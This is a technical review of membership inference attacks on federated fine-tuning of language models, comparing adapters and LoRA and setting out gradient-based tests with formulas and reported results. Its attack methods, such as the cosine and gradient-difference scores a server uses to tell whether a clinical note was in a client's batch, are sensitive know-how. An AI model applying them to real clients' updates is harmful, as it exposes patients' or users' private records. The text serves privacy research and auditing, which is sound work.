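# Membership inference from shared gradients in federated fine-tuning of language models with adapters and LoRA

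## Federated fine-tuning, small trainable modules and membership inference

Federated fine-tuning adapts one language model to text that several organisations hold but cannot pool. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's weights. The server merges the changes and sends back an updated model. Membership inference uses whatever this process exposes to try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

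Hospitals are the standard example of federated fine-tuning. The US National Cancer Institute is paying four centres to tune MedGemma, Google's medical language model, to match cancer patients to clinical trials more accurately, while patient data stay at each site (NCI, 2026). In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on clinical notes from several institutions to identify medical problems, drugs and tests, and tried the method on notes from the Yale New Haven Health System. The sites exchanged only small trainable modules, which cut communication by 98.5% compared with sending the whole model. *Fed-XLM-R* uses a similar design to classify mental-health messages by how urgently the writer needs care.

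Suppose five hospitals jointly tune a classifier that reads a clinical note and decides whether the patient may suit a trial. An attacker who runs the server has a copy of one patient's note and wants to know whether the third hospital trained on it. Because the attacker already has the text, a correct answer adds only the note's context, and the harm depends on how the hospital chose its data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example in which every record in the training set comes from a patient with a certain infection, so membership reveals the infection. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cancer-prediction model, which is a weaker example because such a model normally needs records from people without cancer too. In that case, membership shows little more than that the person was a patient there.

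### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written as θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model is on a set of records, and its gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning and described the round that later systems still follow. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters θₜ to a selection of clients, as the literature calls the organisations or devices that hold the data. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, put the usual number at 5 to 10 when the clients are hospitals or data centres, and at hundreds or thousands when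 they are phones. Each client k draws a batch of its own records, runs the model on them, and computes a gradient:

gₖ = ∇L(θₜ; batchₖ)

The client sends gₖ to the server and keeps the records. With K clients and a step size η (the learning rate), the server averages what it has received and updates the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/K)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

This is FedSGD in the form that *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses for its attack. In the original version, McMahan and colleagues had each client treat all its local data as a single batch, and weighted each client by its number of records. The difference matters for privacy because a gradient over a hospital's entire archive may mix the contributions of many thousands of notes, rather than 16.

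FedAvg, from the same 2016 paper, has the client do more work before it reports. Starting from θₜ, the client goes through its data batch by batch, applying

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; batch)

each time, and after one or more passes it sends the final parameters, or equivalently their difference from θₜ. A hospital with 1,600 notes and a batch size of 16 takes 100 such steps in one pass. The server receives the total of the 100 steps and none of the individual gradients. Apart from the first, the client computed each gradient at parameter values that the server never received. Zhao and colleagues count this as a privacy benefit, since the intermediate states stay hidden. If the client takes just one step, the two schemes coincide: the change in parameters is −ηgₖ, and dividing by −η returns the gradient.

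FedAvg became popular because it needs far fewer rounds of communication than synchronised gradient descent, 10 to 100 times fewer in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. Deng and colleagues study FedSGD, where the client exposes one fresh gradient per round. Results for one scheme may not hold for the other.

### What the client trains

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden vector, and each layer computes a new hidden vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. A hidden vector has 768 numbers in BERT-Base, a small model from 2018 that appears often in this literature, and 4,096 in Llama3-8B. A batch of 16 notes with 200 tokens each enters a layer as 3,200 hidden vectors.

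Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, so in a federated setting each client sends a gradient for every one of them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the pre-trained parameters and trains a few others. The most relevant forms here are adapters and LoRA.

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed the adapter as a narrow block inserted into the frozen model. It takes a hidden vector h of width n, projects it down to a smaller width m, applies a nonlinear function σ to each number, projects the result back up to width n, and adds it to the original vector:

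h ← h + W_up σ(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

W_down is an m × n matrix, W_up is n × m, and the two b terms are short lists of constants. The block has 2nm + n + m parameters. Houlsby and colleagues used between 0.5% and 8% as many parameters as the original model. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, their adapters averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters per task.

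LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the architecture alone and trains a correction to an existing weight matrix. Where the frozen layer computes W₀x from an input x, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, compute

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here A is an r × n matrix that reduces the input to r numbers, B expands these r numbers to the width of the output, and the constant α scales the correction. The rank r is usually small. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the model starts out identical to the pre-trained model.

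Full tuning of a square matrix of width 768 trains 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × 768 for A and 768 × 8 for B, or 12,288 in total, which is about 2% as many. Applying LoRA to the query and value matrices (two of the matrices in a layer's attention mechanism) in all twelve layers of a model of that width gives 294,912 trainable parameters. This agrees with the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues report for RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT-Base. Full tuning of RoBERTa-base trains 125 million.

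With PEFT, the client sends updates only for the small module. This shrinks the update but doesn't hide the model from the server, which already has the frozen part because it distributed the model or because the model is public. The server can therefore run any text through the same layers that the client used.

### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who controls the data, and an attacker, who guesses whether a target record is in it. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) fixes the target record in advance and uses a fair coin flip to determine whether it is included. When the attacker observes a federated update, the game runs as follows.

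1. The challenger fixes a target record, for instance the patient's note, and draws the other records of a client's batch at random.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the target goes into the batch; on tails another record takes its place.
3. The client computes its update on the batch.
4. The attacker receives the model parameters, the update and the target record, and guesses heads or tails.

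An attacker who ignores the update is right half the time. Salem and colleagues measure success by the advantage, 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. They point out that the choice of target changes what the game measures. Drawing targets at random measures the risk to an average record, but the risk to an unusual record can be much higher.

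In this setting, a member is a record in the data used to compute the observed update. For FedSGD with one batch per round, that means a record in that round's batch. A note in the hospital's training set that was not in the batch counts as a non-member for that round, so an attacker who wants to know whether the hospital trained on it at all has to repeat the test each round. With FedAvg and a full pass over the data, one update covers every record the client has. Deng and colleagues count only exact matches, so if the attack flags a note because a similar one was in the batch, they score it as a failure. This strict rule is sensible for a claim about a particular patient, although a near-copy of a note can be just as revealing in a medical setting.

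The attacker here is an honest-but-curious server. It sends out the correct model and averages the updates as agreed, but it analyses everything it receives. A dishonest server, which alters the model to extract more information, is a stronger attacker. Cryptographic secure aggregation weakens both by showing the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

Most research on membership inference concerns an attacker who can only query the finished model. This attacker relies on memorisation, meaning that the model behaves differently on records it was trained on. The simplest such attack classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran it against a well-trained image classifier, and it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A server that receives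 gradients does not have to wait for memorisation, because the client computes the gradient directly from the records in the batch. The gradient therefore contains information about those records from the first pass, before the model can overfit. Bai and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that attackers on conventional training mostly see a released model's outputs, whereas those inside a federated system can also see gradients and successive versions of the model during training.

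### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Attacks usually compute a score for the target record, higher when the record looks more like a member, and call it a member when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

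If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 flags one member and no non-members, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. A threshold of 0.3 flags both members and one non-member, for a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 50%. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. In this example, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means that every member scores above every non-member. Carlini and colleagues warn, however, that the AUC averages over error rates no practical attacker would accept.

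### The test data

The central experiments on federated language models use public text-classification datasets instead of clinical notes. CoLA contains 8,551 English sentences, each labeled as grammatically acceptable or not. SST-5 has 8,544 sentences from film reviews, graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Yelp-tip has about 1.3 million customer comments on businesses, most of them short but some much longer. IMDB contains 25,000 full film reviews for sentiment classification.

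The datasets differ greatly in text length, which matters more than their subject. Deng and colleagues give average lengths of 7.7 for CoLA, 11.4 for Yelp-tip, 19.1 for SST-5 and 233.8 for IMDB. They label these as characters, but the figures only make sense as words or tokens, since few English sentences are eight characters long. A clinical note is probably closer in length to an IMDB review than to a CoLA sentence.

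### Two views of what small modules leak

Both positions in the current dispute go back to the 2016 paper. McMahan and colleagues reasoned that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and "will generally contain much less". They conceded an exception in a footnote. If a model represents text only by which words it contains, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

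One view is that PEFT improves privacy, because a client that sends only 2% as many numbers as in full fine-tuning gives an attacker less information. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) list privacy preservation among LoRA's significant advantages in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*. Experiments in *FedPETuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) support this view. When the researchers tried to reconstruct clients' text from uploaded gradients, the precision of the recovered words was on average 40.7% lower with small modules than with full fine-tuning.

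The opposing view holds that the number of trainable parameters is the wrong measure of privacy risk. The gradient of a module's first layer is built from the hidden vectors that enter it, so a server with a candidate record can compute that record's hidden vectors and check whether they are consistent with the gradient. Deng and colleagues use this check in their attack, ProjRes, and report an AUC of 1.000 on CoLA and SST-5 for all four models they tested with adapters. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because reconstructing an unknown record is much harder than recognising one the server already has. Small modules could hinder reconstruction and still permit membership inference.

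Four questions remain in dispute. The first is how well a near-perfect AUC on short public texts predicts the success of an attacker who must name a particular patient and can tolerate very few false accusations. The second is how the module's size relative to the batch affects the attack. Deng and colleagues' main experiments used adapters half as wide as the model (384 for BERT-Base), and a rank-8 LoRA module has far less room for the 3,200 hidden vectors of 16 moderately long notes. The third is what the server receives, since the attack assumes one client's gradient for one batch, and FedAvg or secure aggregation would give the server an update that blends more data. The fourth is whether a client can add enough noise to its updates, as differential privacy requires, or withhold enough of them, and still train a useful classifier.

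## The case that small updates protect clients' records

People who expect small modules to protect clients usually believe either that an update with fewer numbers carries less information about the batch, or that training only a few parameters leaves less of the data in the model. Both ideas have experimental support, and for LoRA each also has a mathematical version.

### What a smaller update leaves out

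Suppose a client fully fine-tunes a weight matrix W₀ and sends its gradient, G. With LoRA on the same matrix, and leaving out the constant α/r, the chain rule gives the two gradients that the client sends instead:

∂L/∂A = BᵀG and ∂L/∂B = GAᵀ

The server knows A and B, so if it had G it could compute both of these. It usually cannot recover G from them, because multiplying G by a thin matrix discards most of it. At any given state of the model, a LoRA update therefore cannot reveal more about the batch than the full gradient of the same matrix would. This argument does not quantify how much less the update reveals, and it does not apply to adapters, which are new layers with gradients of their own.

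A small update seems to give an attacker far too few numbers to reconstruct the text. At width 768, the 3,200 hidden vectors of a 16-note batch contain about 2.5 million unknown numbers. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base gives the attacker 125 million known numbers to match them against, while the rank-8 LoRA update described earlier gives only 294,912. Real text is far more predictable than arbitrary vectors, so the attacker's position is better than this count suggests, but reconstruction is still clearly harder from the LoRA update than from the full one.

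*FedPETuning* was an early test of this idea on language models. Zhang and colleagues used Deep Leakage from Gradients, a 2019 attack. The attacker starts with a random dummy input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the dummy until its gradient resembles the one the client sent. If the gradients match well, the dummy should resemble the client's text. They ran the attack against RoBERTa-base on 128 examples from MNLI, a GLUE dataset of sentence pairs. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning (which trains extra vectors that accompany the input) and BitFit (which trains only the model's bias terms).

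The 40.7% average fall in the precision of recovered words comes from this experiment. Larger batches made the attack less successful, but batch size made little difference with small modules, which Zhang and colleagues saw as an advantage for clients that lack the memory for large batches. Small modules also performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Across six GLUE tasks in federated training, full fine-tuning averaged 83.1, adapters 82.4 and LoRA 81.0. Adapters cut communication 60-fold and LoRA 141-fold.

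Adapters leaked the most of the four small modules, although prefix tuning sent about five times as many numbers, which fits poorly with the idea that size determines leakage. Zhang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that adapter layers encode the input separately and so "remember" it more easily. That explanation would make leakage depend on what a module computes rather than how many parameters it has. The experiment was also small and used a single attack, which depends on a difficult numerical search. When such a search fails, the information may be missing from the gradient, or the search may have got stuck.

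### LoRA as training with noise

The most ambitious argument for the protective view is that LoRA's random starting matrix works like the noise in differentially private training. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2026), in *Lora Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, studied a variant in which A keeps its random initial value and only B trains. Starting from B = 0, T steps of gradient descent with gradients G₁ to G_T give

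B_T = −η(G₁ + … + G_T)Aᵀ

and the adapted weight matrix becomes

W_T = W₀ + B_T A = W₀ − η(G₁ + … + G_T)AᵀA

Ordinary gradient descent on the full matrix has the same form without the factor AᵀA. Each term can therefore be split into the ordinary gradient and a remainder, with I as the identity matrix:

GAᵀA = G + G(AᵀA − I)

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi treat the remainder as noise. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/r, then AᵀA equals I on average, so the noise averages to zero. For one row q of the gradient, the noise in coordinate j has variance (‖q‖² + qⱼ²)/r, so a lower rank means more noise. Its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the input width n grows. Over all coordinates, the expected squared length of the noise is (n + 1)/r times that of q. At width 768 and rank 8 this factor is 96, so the noise is typically about ten times as long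 as the gradient row. If A trains too, as in standard LoRA, the same expression holds approximately for small step sizes.

LoRA's noise comes from multiplying every gradient by the same AᵀA, whereas private training draws fresh noise at every step. LoRA's noise is also random only to someone who does not know A. In federated LoRA, the server normally distributes A, or needs it to combine the clients' updates, so an honest-but-curious server can account for the multiplication exactly.

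#### What the theorem covers

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's theorem guarantees Rényi differential privacy, a variant that converts into the standard form, for the final adapted matrices W_T. The theorem assumes, among other things, that only these final matrices become public, and it does not cover the updates that a client sends during training.

- A is Gaussian and frozen, and B starts at zero and trains by plain gradient descent with batches of b records.
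- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the parameters.
- No single record's gradient has a norm above C.
- The summed gradient S = G₁ + … + G_T is well spread out, in the sense that the smallest eigenvalue of SSᵀ is at least some positive number λ.
- The quantity Γ = ηβbλ / (4C²T((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − 1)), where the superscript T is the number of steps, is greater than 1.

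Under these conditions the guarantee becomes stronger as the rank falls or the batch grows, and weaker as training goes on.

The condition on Γ is very hard to meet without adding noise. S has a norm of at most TC, so if W₀ has d rows, the smallest eigenvalue of SSᵀ is at most T²C²/d. Since (1 + ηβ)ᵀ − 1 is at least ηβT, Γ is at most b/(4d). GPT-2's query matrix has 768 rows, so the batch would need more than 3,072 records to meet the condition. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's experiments on GPT-2 used batches of 8 and 16, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those models.

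A second paper casts doubt on the theorem even where its conditions hold. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, proved that multiplying a gradient matrix by AᵀA cannot provide differential privacy without added noise. Two rows and one training step are enough to see the problem. Write M = AᵀA, and let g₁ and g₂ be two rows of the gradient. Someone who compares W₁ with W₀ learns y₁ = g₁M and y₂ = g₂M. Because M is symmetric, these must satisfy

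y₁ · g₂ = y₂ · g₁

An attacker who knows all but one record in the batch can compute g₁ and g₂ twice, once with the target and once with a substitute. Without knowing A, the attacker can then check which pair satisfies the equation, since the pair from the actual batch always does and the other almost never does. Standard LoRA has the same weakness at its first step, because B = 0 makes the gradient for A zero and leaves A unchanged.

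The two papers differ in how they treat the final multiplication by A. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi base their theorem on a lemma about GAᵀ with A kept secret, but the released matrix contains GAᵀA, and the extra factor reveals information about A. Hu, Düngler and colleagues prove a guarantee for a gradient with a single row, where there is no second row to compare, provided that replacing one record barely changes the gradient's direction. They also show that once a client adds some Gaussian noise, the random projection can strengthen the protection beyond what the noise alone provides, so low rank may help a formal defence even though it isn't one by itself.

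Hu, Düngler and colleagues confirmed the negative result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images. Over 2,000 trials with noise-free LoRA, a membership attack had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512. The attacker knew all the other training records and chose the target to be as conspicuous as possible. These are the right assumptions for testing a claim of differential privacy, but a hospital's server would not normally know the other 15 notes in a batch. They therefore see no conflict with studies in which weaker attackers did worse against LoRA.

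### What finished models remember

LoRA often makes finished models harder to attack, whether or not the theory holds. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, PubMed texts and the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard collection of English text. They applied rank-16 LoRA to the query matrices and trained for 20 epochs, or passes over the data. Their attack compares a text's loss under the tuned model with its loss under a reference model trained on separate data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

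| Data | Method | Perplexity | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Full fine-tuning | 18.49 | 0.876 | 13.0% |
| Enron | LoRA | 19.66 | 0.757 | 8.1% |
| Enron | LoRA, A frozen | 21.90 | 0.614 | 4.5% |
| PubMed | Full fine-tuning | 16.64 | 0.929 | 6.5% |
| PubMed | LoRA | 18.82 | 0.816 | 2.7% |
| PubMed | LoRA, A frozen | 20.85 | 0.546 | 2.4% |
| PTB | Full fine-tuning | 27.70 | 0.963 | 65.8% |
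| PTB | LoRA | 31.18 | 0.961 | 59.9% |
| PTB | LoRA, A frozen | 37.93 | 0.952 | 55.6% |

The attack became much weaker on Enron and PubMed, especially with LoRA's A matrix frozen, but hardly changed on PTB. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack still identified more than half of the PTB members, although LoRA had made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. If a mechanism protected records by design, its effect should not depend so heavily on the dataset.

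Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, provide the most direct evidence from a federated system. They simulated three hospitals, each with a different medical question-answering dataset, and planted real clinical records in all three from the i2b2 collection, which has 1,304 records from 296 patients. They repeated 30% of the records ten times, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. The clients fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama 2 7B and Mistral v0.3 7B with FedAvg for five rounds, each covering the local data once.

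To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the finished model the first 10 to 500 tokens of a planted record and checked whether it produced the next 50. LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to 10 compared with full fine-tuning. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral. Accuracy on medical benchmarks was similar under the two methods. Llama 2 7B scored 0.493 with LoRA and 0.511 with full fine-tuning, while Mistral scored 0.608 with LoRA and 0.602 with full fine-tuning.

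In a separate experiment, Bossy and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the pooled data without federation, and the rank strongly affected how many of the repeated records the model reproduced exactly. It reproduced none at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64 and almost 50% at rank 1,024. LoRA alone is therefore a weak guarantee of privacy, and a hospital that raises the rank to improve its classifier could lose most of the privacy benefit.

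The same pattern appears with a stronger membership attack. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that averaging the loss over a whole text hides signs of membership. Fine-tuning makes specialist terms much easier to predict whether or not a particular text was in the data, and these large changes obscure the smaller ones that distinguish members. Their attack slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text. The membership score is the share of windows in which the tuned model's loss is lower than the original pre-trained model's.

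This attack had an AUC of 0.837 against a fully tuned Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of educational texts. With LoRA, the AUC fell to 0.748 at rank 64, 0.698 at rank 32, 0.634 at rank 16 and 0.578 at rank 8. The TPR at 1% FPR fell from 14.6% to 7.4% at rank 64 and to 1.8% at rank 8, barely above the 1% that guessing would give. Rank 64 weakened the attack about as much as formally private training with a moderate privacy budget, and gave slightly better perplexity.

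*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports even larger differences on XSum, a news summarisation dataset. At a 1% FPR, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduced the TPR from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, from 98.6% to 7.7% for GPT-2-XL and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2 7B. LoRA helped in every case, but the TPR that remained was higher for larger models. The Llama-2 result is the most relevant to a client that tunes a 7-billion-parameter model, and an attacker who finds more than one member in six at a 1% FPR is still a serious concern.

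### Better attacks and fairer comparisons

Some earlier studies concluded that LoRA left little for membership attacks to find. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, argued that those studies had neglected an obvious resource. LoRA modules work only with their original pre-trained model, which is usually public, so an attacker can score a text under both models and take the difference:

score = S(text; pre-trained model) − S(text; tuned model)

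Here S is any quantity that tends to be lower for members, such as the loss. A common phrase has a low loss under both models, so the two values largely cancel, while a text that became easier to predict only after fine-tuning stands out.

Ran and colleagues tested 15 attacks on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. They stopped training after three epochs, when performance on held-out data was close to its best, so that overfitting would not exaggerate the risk. On Llama-2 fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the best attack that did not use the pre-trained model had an AUC of 0.689, and using that model as a reference raised the AUC to 0.775. On AG News, a text-classification task, the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.765. After ten epochs, the best attacks had AUCs close to 1.

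They also varied which parts of Llama-2 received LoRA modules, adjusting the rank to keep the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On AG News, the best AUC was 0.765 with modules on all the main matrices, 0.739 with modules only on the feed-forward layers' "up" and "gate" projections, and 0.597 with modules only on the query, key and value matrices. This is strong evidence against judging privacy by parameter count. It may also help explain the low scores in Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's experiments, which adapted only query matrices.

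Another objection is that LoRA may look private because it has learned less. LoRA gave worse perplexity than full fine-tuning in both the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments above. For Pythia, perplexity was 3.49 with full fine-tuning, 3.77 with LoRA at rank 64 and 3.88 at rank 16. Stopping full fine-tuning early would also reduce memorisation, so a fair test should compare models that perform equally well.

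*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) gives this objection some support. In its membership tests on Llama-2 7B, LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally resistant, with LoRA marginally worse on average. On an image model, LoRA was slightly more resistant.

The more direct comparisons, however, favour LoRA. *SOFT* (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B to the same performance with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and LoRA still gave better protection. Bossy and colleagues tracked accuracy and memorisation throughout the training of Llama 3.2 3B on pooled data, and found less memorisation with LoRA at similar accuracy. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that LoRA can combine privacy, performance and efficiency. Weaker learning probably explains part of LoRA's advantage in some experiments, but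 is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why this does not settle what the server learns

The claim that small updates protect clients' records is therefore reasonably well founded against an attacker who has only the finished model. A hospital's partners and the eventual users of a shared classifier are in this position. Bossy and colleagues studied this kind of attacker by measuring whether one client could extract another's records by prompting. They warned separately that the locally trained models clients transmit may still expose data.

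The server has much more information than an attacker who sees only the finished model, because it receives each client's update before averaging. It can also compute the finished model from those updates, so it can run any attack that works on that model. The AUC of 0.775 in *LoRA-Leak* is therefore a minimum for what a server could achieve in the same setting. Where an attack on the finished model fails, the server might still succeed, because a gradient carries information about its batch whether or not the model goes on to memorise it. Even the gradient-based attacks that Ran and colleagues included use gradients that the attacker computes on the finished model, which differ from the gradient a client sent during training.

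*FedPETuning* did examine the client's gradient, but its attacker had to reconstruct unknown text, which is harder than recognising a known record. The difference in difficulty can be large. For example, nobody can rebuild a document from its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document, but anyone with a copy can recompute the code and check for a match. Gradients lack a fingerprint's cryptographic properties, but an update too small to reconstruct 16 notes could still contain enough information to tell whether a given note was among them.

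Differential privacy would close this gap, because it limits every attack on whatever a client releases. But Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's theorem covers only the final matrices and relies on randomness that the server can see. Once A is known, GAᵀ is a fixed function of the batch and the current model. A server that knew all the other records could compute the update with and without the target and see which matched. An ordinary server knows only the target, so it needs something like Deng and colleagues' projection test. Neither the memorisation studies nor the reconstruction experiment measured how well such a test would work.

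## Gradient attacks built for full models, and why adapters weaken them

To test a client's update for a particular record, a server can start from attacks published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers developed most of these attacks on image classifiers, with clients training every parameter for up to several hundred rounds. Each attack depends on a statistical regularity of that kind of training, and fine-tuning a language model through a small module may disrupt several of these regularities.

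All the attacks use quantities that the server can compute for itself. It has the model, so once it has the target record x and its label, it can calculate the loss L(θ; x) and the gradient that x would produce on its own:

vₓ = ∇L(θ; x)

The server also needs the label. In the trial-matching example, it would need both the note and the hospital's verdict on whether the patient was suitable.

### A trained attack network

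Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, fed these quantities to a second neural network that learned to recognise members. For each version of the model it observes, the attacker computes the target's loss, the output of each layer, the final prediction and the gradient vₓ. Separate parts of the attack network condense each of these inputs, and a final part combines the results into one number:

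score = F(features of x in rounds 1 to T)

If the attacker knows some of the client's records, they can train F on those and on similar records from elsewhere. Otherwise, they can compress the features with an autoencoder, a network trained to summarise its input, and then sort the records into two clusters.

The attack works because training pushes the gradients of training records towards zero. A network with millions of parameters can fit each training record very closely without fitting unseen records equally well, so vₓ tends to differ between members and non-members even when the model's predictions do not.

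In an attack on a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), an honest-but-curious server correctly inferred membership 79.2% of the time. A client that saw only the aggregated updates was right 72.2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues named repeated updates on the same data as a key reason for the attack's accuracy in federated learning.

Later work showed how much the attack depends on that repetition. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) recreated the federated set-up and found severe overfitting. The DenseNet scored 100% on its training images and 55% on new ones. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack was 85.1% accurate with five snapshots from epochs 100 to 300, but only 57.4% accurate with five from epochs 5 to 25. Fine-tuning a language model usually ends well before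 epoch 25.

### Loss and how quickly it falls

Loss-based attacks are much simpler. The basic federated version averages the target's loss over the rounds:

score = −(1/T) [L(θ₁; x) + … + L(θ_T; x)]

Two variants use the first model as a reference, much as *LoRA-Leak* uses the pre-trained one. One computes the difference L(θ₀; x) − L(θ_T; x), and the other computes the ratio L(θ₀; x) / L(θ_T; x). All three attacks depend on training lowering the loss more on members than on other records.

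None of these scores uses the client's gradient directly, which is a serious weakness in FedSGD. The server fixes θₜ before the client computes its gradient on the batch. During the first pass through the data, a record in the current batch has had no more influence on θₜ than a record outside it, so its loss under θₜ contains no information about membership. In later passes, the loss may show that the client has trained on the record before, but not that the record is in this batch.

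The server can get around this by applying the client's gradient g to the model itself and measuring the target's loss before and after the step. For a small step size η,

L(θ; x) − L(θ − ηg; x) ≈ η g · vₓ

The drop in loss is approximately η times the inner product of the client's gradient and the target's gradient. A one-step loss test is therefore close to the direct gradient comparisons described below and has the same weaknesses.

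Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, used the whole history of training instead of its endpoints. They record the model's confidence c in the correct label after each round u and fit a straight line through the values. The score is the line's slope:

slope = Σ (u − ū)(cᵤ − c̄) / Σ (u − ū)²

Here ū and c̄ are averages over the rounds. Suppose the confidence over four rounds is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on one record, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on another. The slopes are 0.23 and 0.10, so the first record looks more like a member. The test is based on the assumption that the model learns its training records faster than it learns to handle unseen ones.

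With four clients training a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the slope test found 54.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The averaged loss found 1.6%, barely better than guessing. But the model classified all its training images correctly and only 34% of new ones, and a gap that large makes members easier to detect with any test of this kind. On a set of simple medical images, where the model classified nearly all training and new images correctly, no attack had an AUC above 0.51.

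The slope test also did worse under FedSGD than under FedAvg. When applied to the shared global model on CIFAR-10, it found 8.4% of members under FedAvg and 1.9% under FedSGD, at a 0.5% false positive rate. Chang and colleagues suspected that fluctuations in FedSGD training caused the drop. Their FedSGD clients computed each gradient on all their local data, so the result does not directly apply to batches of 16.

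Zari and colleagues had tried a similar idea earlier, training a small network on the history of the model's scores for the correct label. Against AlexNet, the attack was right 89.5% of the time using epochs 100 to 300, and 64.0% using epochs 5 to 25. Using the last ten of 300 epochs, its accuracy was 87.9% with the label and 78.6% when it relied on the uncertainty of the model's prediction instead. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, extended the approach by tracking the last layer's gradients over many rounds.

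### Comparing the target's gradient with the client's

A client's gradient is built from the gradients of the records in its batch, so a natural test is to look for the target's gradient inside it. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, proposed two ways of doing this. Write the sum of the gradients of the b records in the batch as

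u = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_b

If the client sends the average, the server multiplies it by b to obtain u. The cosine test measures how closely the target's gradient lines up with the sum:

score = u · vₓ / (‖u‖ ‖vₓ‖)

The gradient-difference test measures how much shorter the sum becomes when the server subtracts the target's gradient:

score = ‖u‖² − ‖u − vₓ‖² = 2u · vₓ − ‖vₓ‖²

Both tests depend on the gradients of different records being nearly orthogonal, with inner products close to zero. Li and colleagues found that the gradients of large image classifiers behave like independent random vectors once the model performs well on new data. Such vectors are almost orthogonal in high dimensions because the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√N, where N is the number of entries, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

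If the gradients are exactly orthogonal, the gradient-difference test separates members from non-members perfectly. For a member, vₓ is one of the terms in u, and its inner products with all the other terms are zero. That leaves u · vₓ = ‖vₓ‖², so the score is

2‖vₓ‖² − ‖vₓ‖² = +‖vₓ‖²

For a non-member, every term in u · vₓ is zero and the score is −‖vₓ‖². The server can therefore set the threshold at zero without knowing anything else about the client's data. But if the server did not multiply a 16-record average by 16, a member would score −0.875‖vₓ‖² and a non-member −‖vₓ‖². Ordinary differences in ‖vₓ‖ between records could easily hide that gap.

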